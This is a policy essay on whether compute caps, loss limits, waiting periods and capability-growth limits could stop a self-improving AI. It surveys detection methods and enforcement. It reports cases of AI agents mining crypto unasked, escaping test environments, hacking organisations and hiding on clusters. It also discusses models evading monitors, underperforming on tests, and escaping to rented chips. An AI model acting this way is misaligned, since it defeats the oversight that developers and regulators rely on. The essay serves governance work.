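The two elasticities predict almost the same pace at the growing company, 5.0 and 5.6. No outside observer could distinguish them, since even METR, with inside access, could only place the acceleration between 1.3 and 3. Under a limit on research compute, the predictions differ by a factor of five or more once labour is abundant. We therefore cannot tell from Anthropic's progress whether such a limit would nearly halt the search or hardly affect it.

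The last row assumes that labour can grow even as compute for experiments shrinks. That is realistic if the limit applies only to training, because the developer can use its other chips to run more AI researchers, but much less realistic if the limit covers all compute. If AI does nearly all the research, a tenfold cut in total compute reduces both experiments and researchers to a tenth, and the formula then gives a tenth of the pace at any elasticity. More efficient ways of running the AI would gradually restore some of the lost labour.

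Barnett gives the example of a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month for everything a developer does. Half of that could run about 100 copies of the example model around the clock at 10 tokens a second. The other half would be enough for about 2,000 training runs the size of a NanoGPT record attempt. This is still a respectable research group, but it is tiny compared with the one the same model could form on the hardware that trained it.

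A company could measure the elasticity directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI researchers instead of people to make the experiment cheaper. Asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. A regulator could require such tests before deciding how much research compute to allow. Without them, assuming an elasticity of at least 0.83 is safer, because a limit based on a lower value could leave the search running at full speed while the regulator believed it had nearly stopped.

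## Applying the limit to the AI itself as well as to its developer

Compute limits are rules for companies and governments. A fine gives a developer a reason to control its AI, but it does not directly restrain the AI. The argument that a limit would contain a self-improving AI has four premises:

- A much better successor would need a training run larger than the limit.
- The AI cannot start such a run on its own authority.
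- The AI cannot put new weights into service before someone has reviewed them.
- The AI cannot obtain compute that the rule does not count.

If all four premises are true, the AI cannot deploy a much better version of itself unless people let it. The premise about review covers improvements that fit under the limit, such as small fine-tunes. The premise about large runs becomes less likely to hold as training methods improve. The other two depend on security and enforcement.

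### Who can start a training run

On a shared cluster, software called a scheduler assigns chips to jobs and can reject any job that exceeds an account's quota. A developer could therefore give its AI agents enough chips for experiments but too few to train a large model. Suppose the agents can use 1,000 H100s, or 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster. Pretraining the example model on those chips would take about 290 days, but fine-tuning it on 10^9 tokens would take 25 minutes.

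A compute quota fails if an agent can get chips some other way or use them for its own purposes. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), a research team affiliated with Alibaba found that an agent it was training had tried to mine cryptocurrency without being asked, which set off internal security alarms. Although mining is not training, the agent was trying to start a computing job without permission.

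METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

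That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left their test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI paused model development in July and again in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing, for which METR's president wrote *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Although these incidents were not unauthorised training runs, they make it harder to assume that an agent will stay within its permissions.

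An AI can ask for chips, so it may not need to take them without permission. Anthropic's staff already struggle to review all the code Claude writes. Someone who approves a training run an AI designed may not know everything the run will do.

Some proposals would require more signatures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes schemes in which a large run starts only after every required party has approved it cryptographically, like the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. The parties could be several governments. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen if one party fails to respond. Extra signatures would make it harder to start a run secretly, but they would not help the signatories understand the code.

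### Who can put new weights into service

Training produces a file of weights, which has no effect until a server loads it. The example model's file is about 200 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit network link can copy in under three minutes. Any longer pause between training a model and using it exists only because the developer chose it.

A limit on training compute does not require such a pause. A developer could program its servers to compare the digital fingerprint of each weight file with a list of approved fingerprints and refuse to load any file that doesn't match. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so this check would catch the small fine-tunes and direct weight edits that fit easily under a compute limit, but it would not catch a new scaffold.

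The check works only if the AI cannot alter the list and the reviewers can recognise a dangerous model. Reviewers may need help from other AI systems, which can accept claims too readily. METR used AI to analyse OpenAI's July incident. Its chief scientist says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the analysis, which he called "very credulous".

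### Chips that serve users can also train

A limit on training leaves the hardware for training in place, because the same chips can run a model and train one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran inference and training at the same time on a single Nvidia H200, using the capacity that inference left spare for the training.

Companies with many users need a lot of this hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that the total inference compute of a widely used model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates a smaller gap, with inference and training compute generally within a factor of ten of each other.

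If a company uses 100,000 H100s to serve its users, those chips could also pretrain the example model in about three days, provided the connections between them are fast enough. An inspector who visited once a month could miss ten such runs. A run on a tenth of the chips would take about a month and disrupt the service much less.

One remedy is to build chips that can exchange data quickly only with a fixed set of others, so that nobody can combine them into a large training cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) questions the long-term value of this restriction, because newer training methods need far less communication between chips. It recommends combining this restriction with measures that track or limit total compute over time.

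### What a limit does in three cases

When the developer and its AI both keep to the limit, the AI can design a successor that needs 10^27 FLOP, but nobody will train it. This slows self-improvement, though the AI can still use scaffolds, small fine-tunes and better training methods.

A developer might instead break the limit deliberately, with its AI's help. Enforcing the limit then depends on whether outsiders can detect the violation and respond. That help could make detection harder, because a secret project that once needed hundreds of engineers might need only a few. MIRI's draft treaty relies heavily on interviews and whistleblowers, and a smaller project has fewer people who could be interviewed or report it.

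An AI could also act without its developer's knowledge. The rule then restrains it only through the developer's quotas, access controls and monitoring, so regulators have to hold the developer responsible for maintaining these. The European Commission may soon test whether it can do that. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, it plans to open proceedings against both companies as early as December 2026. The AI Act exempts some research activities, but the Commission could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

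A developer that has lost control of its AI has good reason to help inspectors find an unauthorised training run, while a cheating developer will try to hide one. Monitoring that does not rely on the developer's honesty would help in both cases.

### Ways to check compliance

Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on compute by how close each is to practical use. The table lists those that could reveal an illegal training run.

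| Method | What it can show | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Which chips each customer used and for how long, but nothing about privately owned clusters | Usable now |
| Inspection of data centres | What is on the site during a visit | Usable now |
| Electricity monitoring | Where large clusters are | Usable now |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like training | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
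| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip | Near-term |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where each chip is | Near-term, although tamper-resistant versions need more research |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations each chip has performed | Needs research and development |
| Verifiable training records | Whether a model came from the run its developer declared | Needs research and development |

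A registry of large clusters gives inspectors a list of places to visit, and a registry of chips helps them find undeclared clusters. The chip registry is practical partly because few factories make advanced chips. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

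These methods are better at finding chips than at showing what the chips are doing. Verifiable training records are meant to fill that gap. The developer regularly saves a copy of the weights during training and records which data it used between copies. An inspector can then repeat part of the training and check that it produces the next copy. But this confirms only how the developer trained a declared model. To rule out a second, secret model, the inspector would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time.

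Counters on every chip could do that accounting. Nvidia's H100s have some, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not for resisting tampering by the owner. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that current chips provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. On that schedule, they would not be common before late 2031.

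### Telling training from inference

A rule that restricts training but allows inference needs a reliable way to tell the two apart. Several experiments in 2026 made progress on this, most of them using electrical measurements.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a classifier that detects training from readings that chips report about themselves, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. It was about 98% accurate across nine types of chip, but it caught only 43% of training under the most effective disguise they tested. An operator who controls the chip's software might also falsify the readings.

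Measurements from outside the chip avoid that second problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier identified the type of work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. An improved detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, even though it had not seen the disguise being tested.

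Kimpson's detector learns what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of training. In his test it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If the recording of permitted work is faulty, the detector can miss training without any warning, so inspectors would have to test it regularly with known training. The experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters, and nobody tried to design a disguise to evade this particular detector.

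Inspectors are unlikely to be able to put a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask whether one power meter for a whole facility would be enough to detect training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the facility's power use rises and falls about once a second, a regular rhythm that inference doesn't produce.

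In simulations, the monitoring method detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The most effective of eight disguises hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, that disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93 to 267%. Nobody has tested the method at a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

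Self-improvement poses two further problems for these detectors. When the example model trains on its own best answers, about 97% of the compute goes on generating answers, which looks like ordinary inference, so the detector has to catch the short periods of training in between. And a model that edits its weights without gradients may never produce the electrical pattern of training. Monitoring the memory for changes to the weights would cover such edits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimated that such monitoring could be feasible in under three years.

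### Training spread over many sites

Most ways of finding illegal training rely on spotting large data centres, which are hard to hide because of their size and power use. But developers can also train one model at many small sites connected by the internet. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 article in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, warned that this could make compute thresholds easy to evade, but acknowledged that nobody knew how far the technique would go.

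In ordinary training, chips exchange data at every step. In the low-communication method DiLoCo, each site has its own copy of the model and trains it for many steps before the sites combine their changes. The sites can compress these changes before sending them. Google DeepMind and several start-ups have improved the method, because it also helps companies that cannot get enough electricity in one place.

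The largest published run of this kind that Rahman found by May 2026 trained Covenant-72B, a model with about 73 billion parameters. The run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half the cap in MIRI's draft and a twentieth of the example model's compute. Its computers spent 94.5% of their time calculating, so slow internet connections wasted little of their capacity.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, then modelled how much hardware a developer would need to pass various thresholds using undeclared sites, each no more powerful than 16 H100s, the limit in MIRI's draft. He assumed ordinary internet connections and about two years of training.

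| Training compute | Number of sites | Cost of hardware | Compute an efficient single-site run would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The model in the first row slightly overshoots its target. The totals in the first column already account for the efficiency lost by combining the work of many sites. In the last row, the developer would use about 75,000 H100s for two years to get a model that a single data centre could train with about a fifth of 10^26 FLOP. This further loss occurs because the small memory at each site forces the developer to train a smaller model for too long.

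The evidence is stronger for the upper rows than for the last one. Rahman fitted his formulas mainly to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. He also assumed that the developer could find enough good training data. But his estimates use published methods, which are still improving.

Evading rules based on large data centres looks easy at 10^24 FLOP, affordable for a company at 10^25, and nearly impractical at 10^26. Lowering a cap to keep up with better training methods moves it towards the levels where training across many small sites works best.

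Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would not help much, because the sites exchange less data than many households. He favours a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. He also recommends limiting undeclared clusters to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which would raise the cost of the 10^25 run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites would mean more purchases and staff, and so more chances for someone to report the project.

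An AI acting alone would have no staff to report it. It would be more likely to rent chips, perhaps from several companies. Kryś and colleagues point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that splitting one run among cloud providers is hard to detect unless the providers share information. Identity checks on customers could make it harder for an AI to open accounts, but Ansari notes that these checks also depend on coordination between providers.

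### Whether anyone would notice

Many people would expect an important unauthorised run to be discovered quickly, because large runs are slow, expensive and conspicuous. Pretraining the example model takes 3,250 H100s for 90 days, which costs about $14 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Rahman cites Meta's experience with Llama 3.1, in which a chip or other component failed about once every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the example run would have about 140 failures, and somebody would have to replace the broken parts. Researchers at AI companies also compete for chips, so they would probably ask why 3,250 were unavailable.

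This argument against secret pretraining is strong for a well-run company today, but weaker for companies with poor monitoring. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's agents gained access to a cluster inside the company and were active for two months before anyone realised what they were doing. They were not training on thousands of chips, which would have been easier to spot, but two months is long enough to complete most of the example run.

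The argument also gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, within two years about 360 chips could train an equally capable model in 90 days. The argument hardly applies to fine-tuning. The example fine-tune on 10^9 tokens takes about 420 chip-hours and costs less than $1,000. That is 0.0006% of the chip-hours available in a month on a 100,000-chip cluster, far too little to show up in a bill or a power reading. A developer would find it only by matching every job on the cluster to a person who had approved it.

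## Adding limits that do not count compute

Small fine-tunes and better training methods get past a compute limit because it measures the compute used to train a model rather than the resulting model. In November and December 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic and several members of Congress proposed limits that measure the model itself or delay its use. To work on a self-improving AI, such a limit would have to keep an improved version from being deployed.

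### A limit on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed in November that AI companies agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. He uses the loss's other name, log-perplexity. For each token of a test text, the model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p) over all the tokens

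A perfect predictor would score 0. The table converts each score L into a typical probability, e^(−L), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | New ability, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model he does not name | About 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
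| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value, even though the steps look small. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, possibly abilities that nobody tests for today. He wants developers to commit not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). He gives no value for the limit.

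OpenAI may not need long to reduce its loss from 0.76 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the company's figures, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The reduction would take less than five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one. However, the newer rate is based on less than a year of models, and Toby Ord suspects that the faster decline is an artefact of measurement. thezvi, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

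### Why a loss limit covers better training methods

A model's loss depends on how much compute goes into pretraining and how well the training method uses it. In the 2020 experiments on scaling laws, ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. If that held for OpenAI's test data, a developer could lower the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 by using about five times the compute, or by using the same compute with a method five times as efficient. A loss limit restricts both approaches, while a FLOP cap restricts only the first.

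Suppose a regulator sets a loss limit equal to the example model's loss. A new training run would have to stop at 10^25 FLOP with the original method, or at 10^24 FLOP with a method ten times as efficient. The permitted compute falls automatically as methods improve, so the regulator does not need to know the rate of improvement, which estimates put anywhere from 1.6 to 60 times a year. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, thinks loss is a much better basis for pacing than compute.

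Pachocki expects AI to find many such methods. OpenAI's models began to produce important mathematical results quite suddenly, and he thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. So far, OpenAI credits its recent acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Pachocki doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will keep up.

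A loss limit would therefore stop a successor improved by better pretraining, and stop it early, since a developer can measure loss throughout a run. But it would not stop the search for better methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites Anthropic's reply for the problem that labs could spend the time at the limit finding better ways to train. An AI could test its ideas in small runs well below the limit and save the good ones. Once companies met the milestone and the limit moved, they could use all the saved methods together, and the next model might be a very large step.

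### What loss leaves out

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. One is that companies cannot easily compare their losses, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens average 4 bytes and another's average 5, two models that predict a text equally well could score 0.76 and 0.95, simply because the second has fewer and longer tokens to predict. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, whose response thezvi reprints, suggests using a different unit:

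bits per byte = log-perplexity / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Both models then score 0.27. Microsoft has already made one direct comparison. With OpenAI's permission, it ran MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set, using the same tokenizer, and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But Suleyman calls this access a special case. A shared test set would have to stay secret, because a model trained on the answers would get a misleadingly low loss.

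Loss also does not correspond to any task, so a regulator who learns that a model has a loss of 0.72 still does not know what the model can do.

Another weakness is that loss has an unknown floor above zero, since no text is fully predictable. Lowering loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65. Near the floor, tiny differences in loss would correspond to large differences in ability, so the factor of five above could be far too low.

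The fourth weakness, which matters most for self-improvement, is that loss does not measure gains made after pretraining. According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If the industry had adopted a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023, OpenAI could still have deployed nearly everything it made until late 2025. An AI that improves itself through reinforcement learning, longer thinking or a new scaffold would never come near such a limit.

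### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan answered in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He shares Pachocki's aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he values loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using loss as a limit is that it doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, such as o3's.

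He also expects developers to game the measure. According to IT之家, he cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to target it. Gaming this one might be easy. A developer close to the limit could end pretraining early and continue much the same training but call it post-training, and Pachocki acknowledges that the line between the phases can blur. The developer could also leave some code out of the training data, which would raise the loss on a test set made of code. The limit would not make the finished model safer in either case.

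A loss limit might even do harm by pushing companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier, riskier reinforcement learning, as Faisal reports. Kaplan would combine several measures instead:

- a score for ability after post-training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research;
- outside auditors who work inside the companies;
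- a delay before a company uses a frontier model to develop the next one.

A limit on capability scores would have caught o3. It could also catch a better scaffold, if the testers used that scaffold and allowed enough tokens. But Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested, and a model that recognised a test might deliberately perform worse.

The score also arrives late, because nobody can test a model's final abilities until it has finished training, and by then it is ready to use. To keep an improved version from being deployed, the score must be paired with a rule against using the model before testing is finished.

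Measuring how much AI speeds up research could give an earlier warning, because the speed-up may become visible before a dangerous successor exists. But METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, is so wide that a company over a limit of 2 times could plausibly claim to be under it.

Kaplan and Pachocki also differ over monitoring. Pachocki wants a successor to chain-of-thought monitors before anyone crosses the limit. Kaplan accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. He still thinks separate monitoring models can catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if developers improve the monitors along with the models being monitored.

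### A wait before a model helps build the next one

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes a limit on the use of new models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the law would apply only to frontier companies and to models much more capable than earlier ones, that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that safety work would be exempt.

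The wait comes between training a model and using it for research, so it applies however much compute the training took. It works equally well whether the improvement came from a larger training run, a better method or reinforcement learning. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

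Burtsev's reproduction number gives an idea of how much slowing to expect. The table assumes that each generation of models produces gains 1.5 times as large as the previous generation's, and shows how much those gains could grow in a year with different waits.

| Time to develop each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 times | 4 times | 2.7 times | 2.3 times |
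| 1 month | 139 times | 29 times | 5 times | 3.4 times |

A 14-day wait makes little difference while each generation takes three months. If post-training alone could produce a better AI researcher every month, the same wait would cut growth to about a fifth of what it would be without the wait. A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, however quickly an AI trained its successors. But the previous model can keep doing capabilities research during the wait, so each generation may bring a larger gain than the table assumes.

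The table also shows why some critics want more. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI calls the proposed waits "too fast" and says the plan would allow AI progress to accelerate dramatically. Even with a 90-day wait, gains in this example more than double in a year, because the wait delays an improved version's work but doesn't prevent it.

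The law might not postpone small improvements at all. A fine-tune or a new scaffold may never count as a much more capable model, and an AI could make dozens of them in 90 days. The law could cover these improvements by comparing each version with the last one that went through a wait, not with the version just before it.

### Who checks the wait, and where safety work ends

Nobody outside Anthropic can currently confirm that it waits the 14 days. The blog Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay provides for no outside check on the wait and no published log of the jobs that use the new model. The company also decides what counts as safety work. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough and presents the wait as an experiment, but he names no bill or sponsor for the law he wants. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, also quoted in Common Dreams, says the only federal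 bill Anthropic has supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

The exemption for safety work makes the wait hard to enforce with technical controls. Software could block servers from loading a new model's weights for 90 days, but safety researchers need those weights from the first day. Once the model is running, the company's compliance depends on what its staff and its other AI systems use the model for.

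Safety research and capabilities research also overlap. For example, a better way to make a model follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests a definition for a related rule that would limit the compute companies spend on improving capabilities. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than overlook work that speeds up AI, and they note that the simplest robust definition would count everything a company does. They are not much concerned with activities that take little compute, which is reasonable for a compute budget but dangerous for a waiting period, because writing a scaffold or running a fine-tune like s1 takes almost no compute.

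The most developed plan for checking comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It works in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, when and on what data. For internal use of a model, the log also shows which model it was and which research jobs it launched.
2. AI systems and people sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work.
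3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of some randomly chosen projects that it classed as other work.
4. An outside auditor verifies them.

Dean and Larsen designed this to confirm that a company had reduced the share of its compute used for capabilities research, for instance from 66% to 20%. They say the same logs could verify a waiting period. An auditor would look up every job that used the new model in its first 90 days and check what each job was for.

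They warn that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to confirm a fall from 66% to 20%, but less reassuring for a ban on a particular use. If the error means 6% of a company's compute, it comes to 6,000 chips on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. By the same optimistic calculation as before, those chips could run more than a million copies of the example model.

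### Limits on how fast capabilities may grow

A law could also directly limit how fast an AI's capabilities grow. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require such limits and place its own evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

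Amodei similarly prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, Diario TI reports. A government agency would set the thresholds and could block the training or deployment of any model that exceeded them without matching improvements in safety. He does not propose values for the thresholds. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, capability thresholds would also eventually replace the 10^25 FLOP threshold that Anthropic recommends. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank AI Futures Project, defines its goal of pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed.

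If a law had let a developer's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by only 7 points a year, half the recent rate, OpenAI would have had to spread the 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 over more than two years. Such a limit would count small updates in full, because the score reflects everything a developer has done to the model. Regulators would not have to add up the compute used for fine-tunes, discarded copies and teacher models, as they would under a cap on post-training compute.

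A limit on growth has the same timing problem as Kaplan's capability score. A developer may discover only after training that its new model is over the limit. The law can forbid deployment, but the model already exists by then, and the developer may be tempted to use it in secret. A regulator would need to forecast the result of a training run to block it before it starts. Loss can help forecast what pretraining will produce, but not how much reinforcement learning will add.

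An average over many benchmarks could also hide the ability that matters most, which is AI research. An AI might become much better at research while its average score rose slowly, so a regulator would need a separate limit for research ability. Common Dreams reports a broader objection from Westover and Sheffield. They think regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might be, and they fear that official approval would let companies continue dangerous work.

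Another difficulty is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. If the top score keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will rise by 21 points in that time, which is nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible by the summer of 2027 and wants rules in place within nine months.

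He places more hope in California, where the governor has recommended giving the state authority to cap the compute that a company devotes to having AIs do AI research. This would still be a compute limit, but it would apply to the search for improvements instead of the training run, so it could slow work on scaffolds and training methods that a training cap does not affect. To enforce it, inspectors would have to distinguish AI research from everything else an AI does, a problem the waiting period also raises.

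### Comparison with a compute cap

| Limit | What it measures | When the result is available | What slips past | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Operations used in training | Before the run, as an estimate | Better methods, scaffolds, longer thinking, small fine-tunes | Cloud providers and inspectors |
| Loss limit | How badly the pretrained model predicts held-out text | During pretraining | Reinforcement learning, scaffolds, longer thinking | Anyone with access to the model and a suitable test set |
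| Kaplan's set of measures | Ability, evasion of monitoring, effect on AI research | Mostly after training | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out | Auditors inside the company |
| Waiting period | Time between training a model and using it for capabilities research | As soon as training ends | Capabilities work labelled as safety work, small updates | Auditors with complete job logs |
| Limit on growth | Rise in ability over time | After training, or earlier as a forecast | Abilities that the tests miss, secret use before testing | Government evaluators inside the company |

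A compute cap does best in the last column. Large training runs need chips and electricity, which inspectors can partly trace without the developer's help. The other limits depend on access to the model, its test results or the company's logs. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but thezvi says the companies have not fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

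An AI that had escaped its developer's control would not appear in those logs. If it copied itself to rented chips, it could skip both the tests and the wait.
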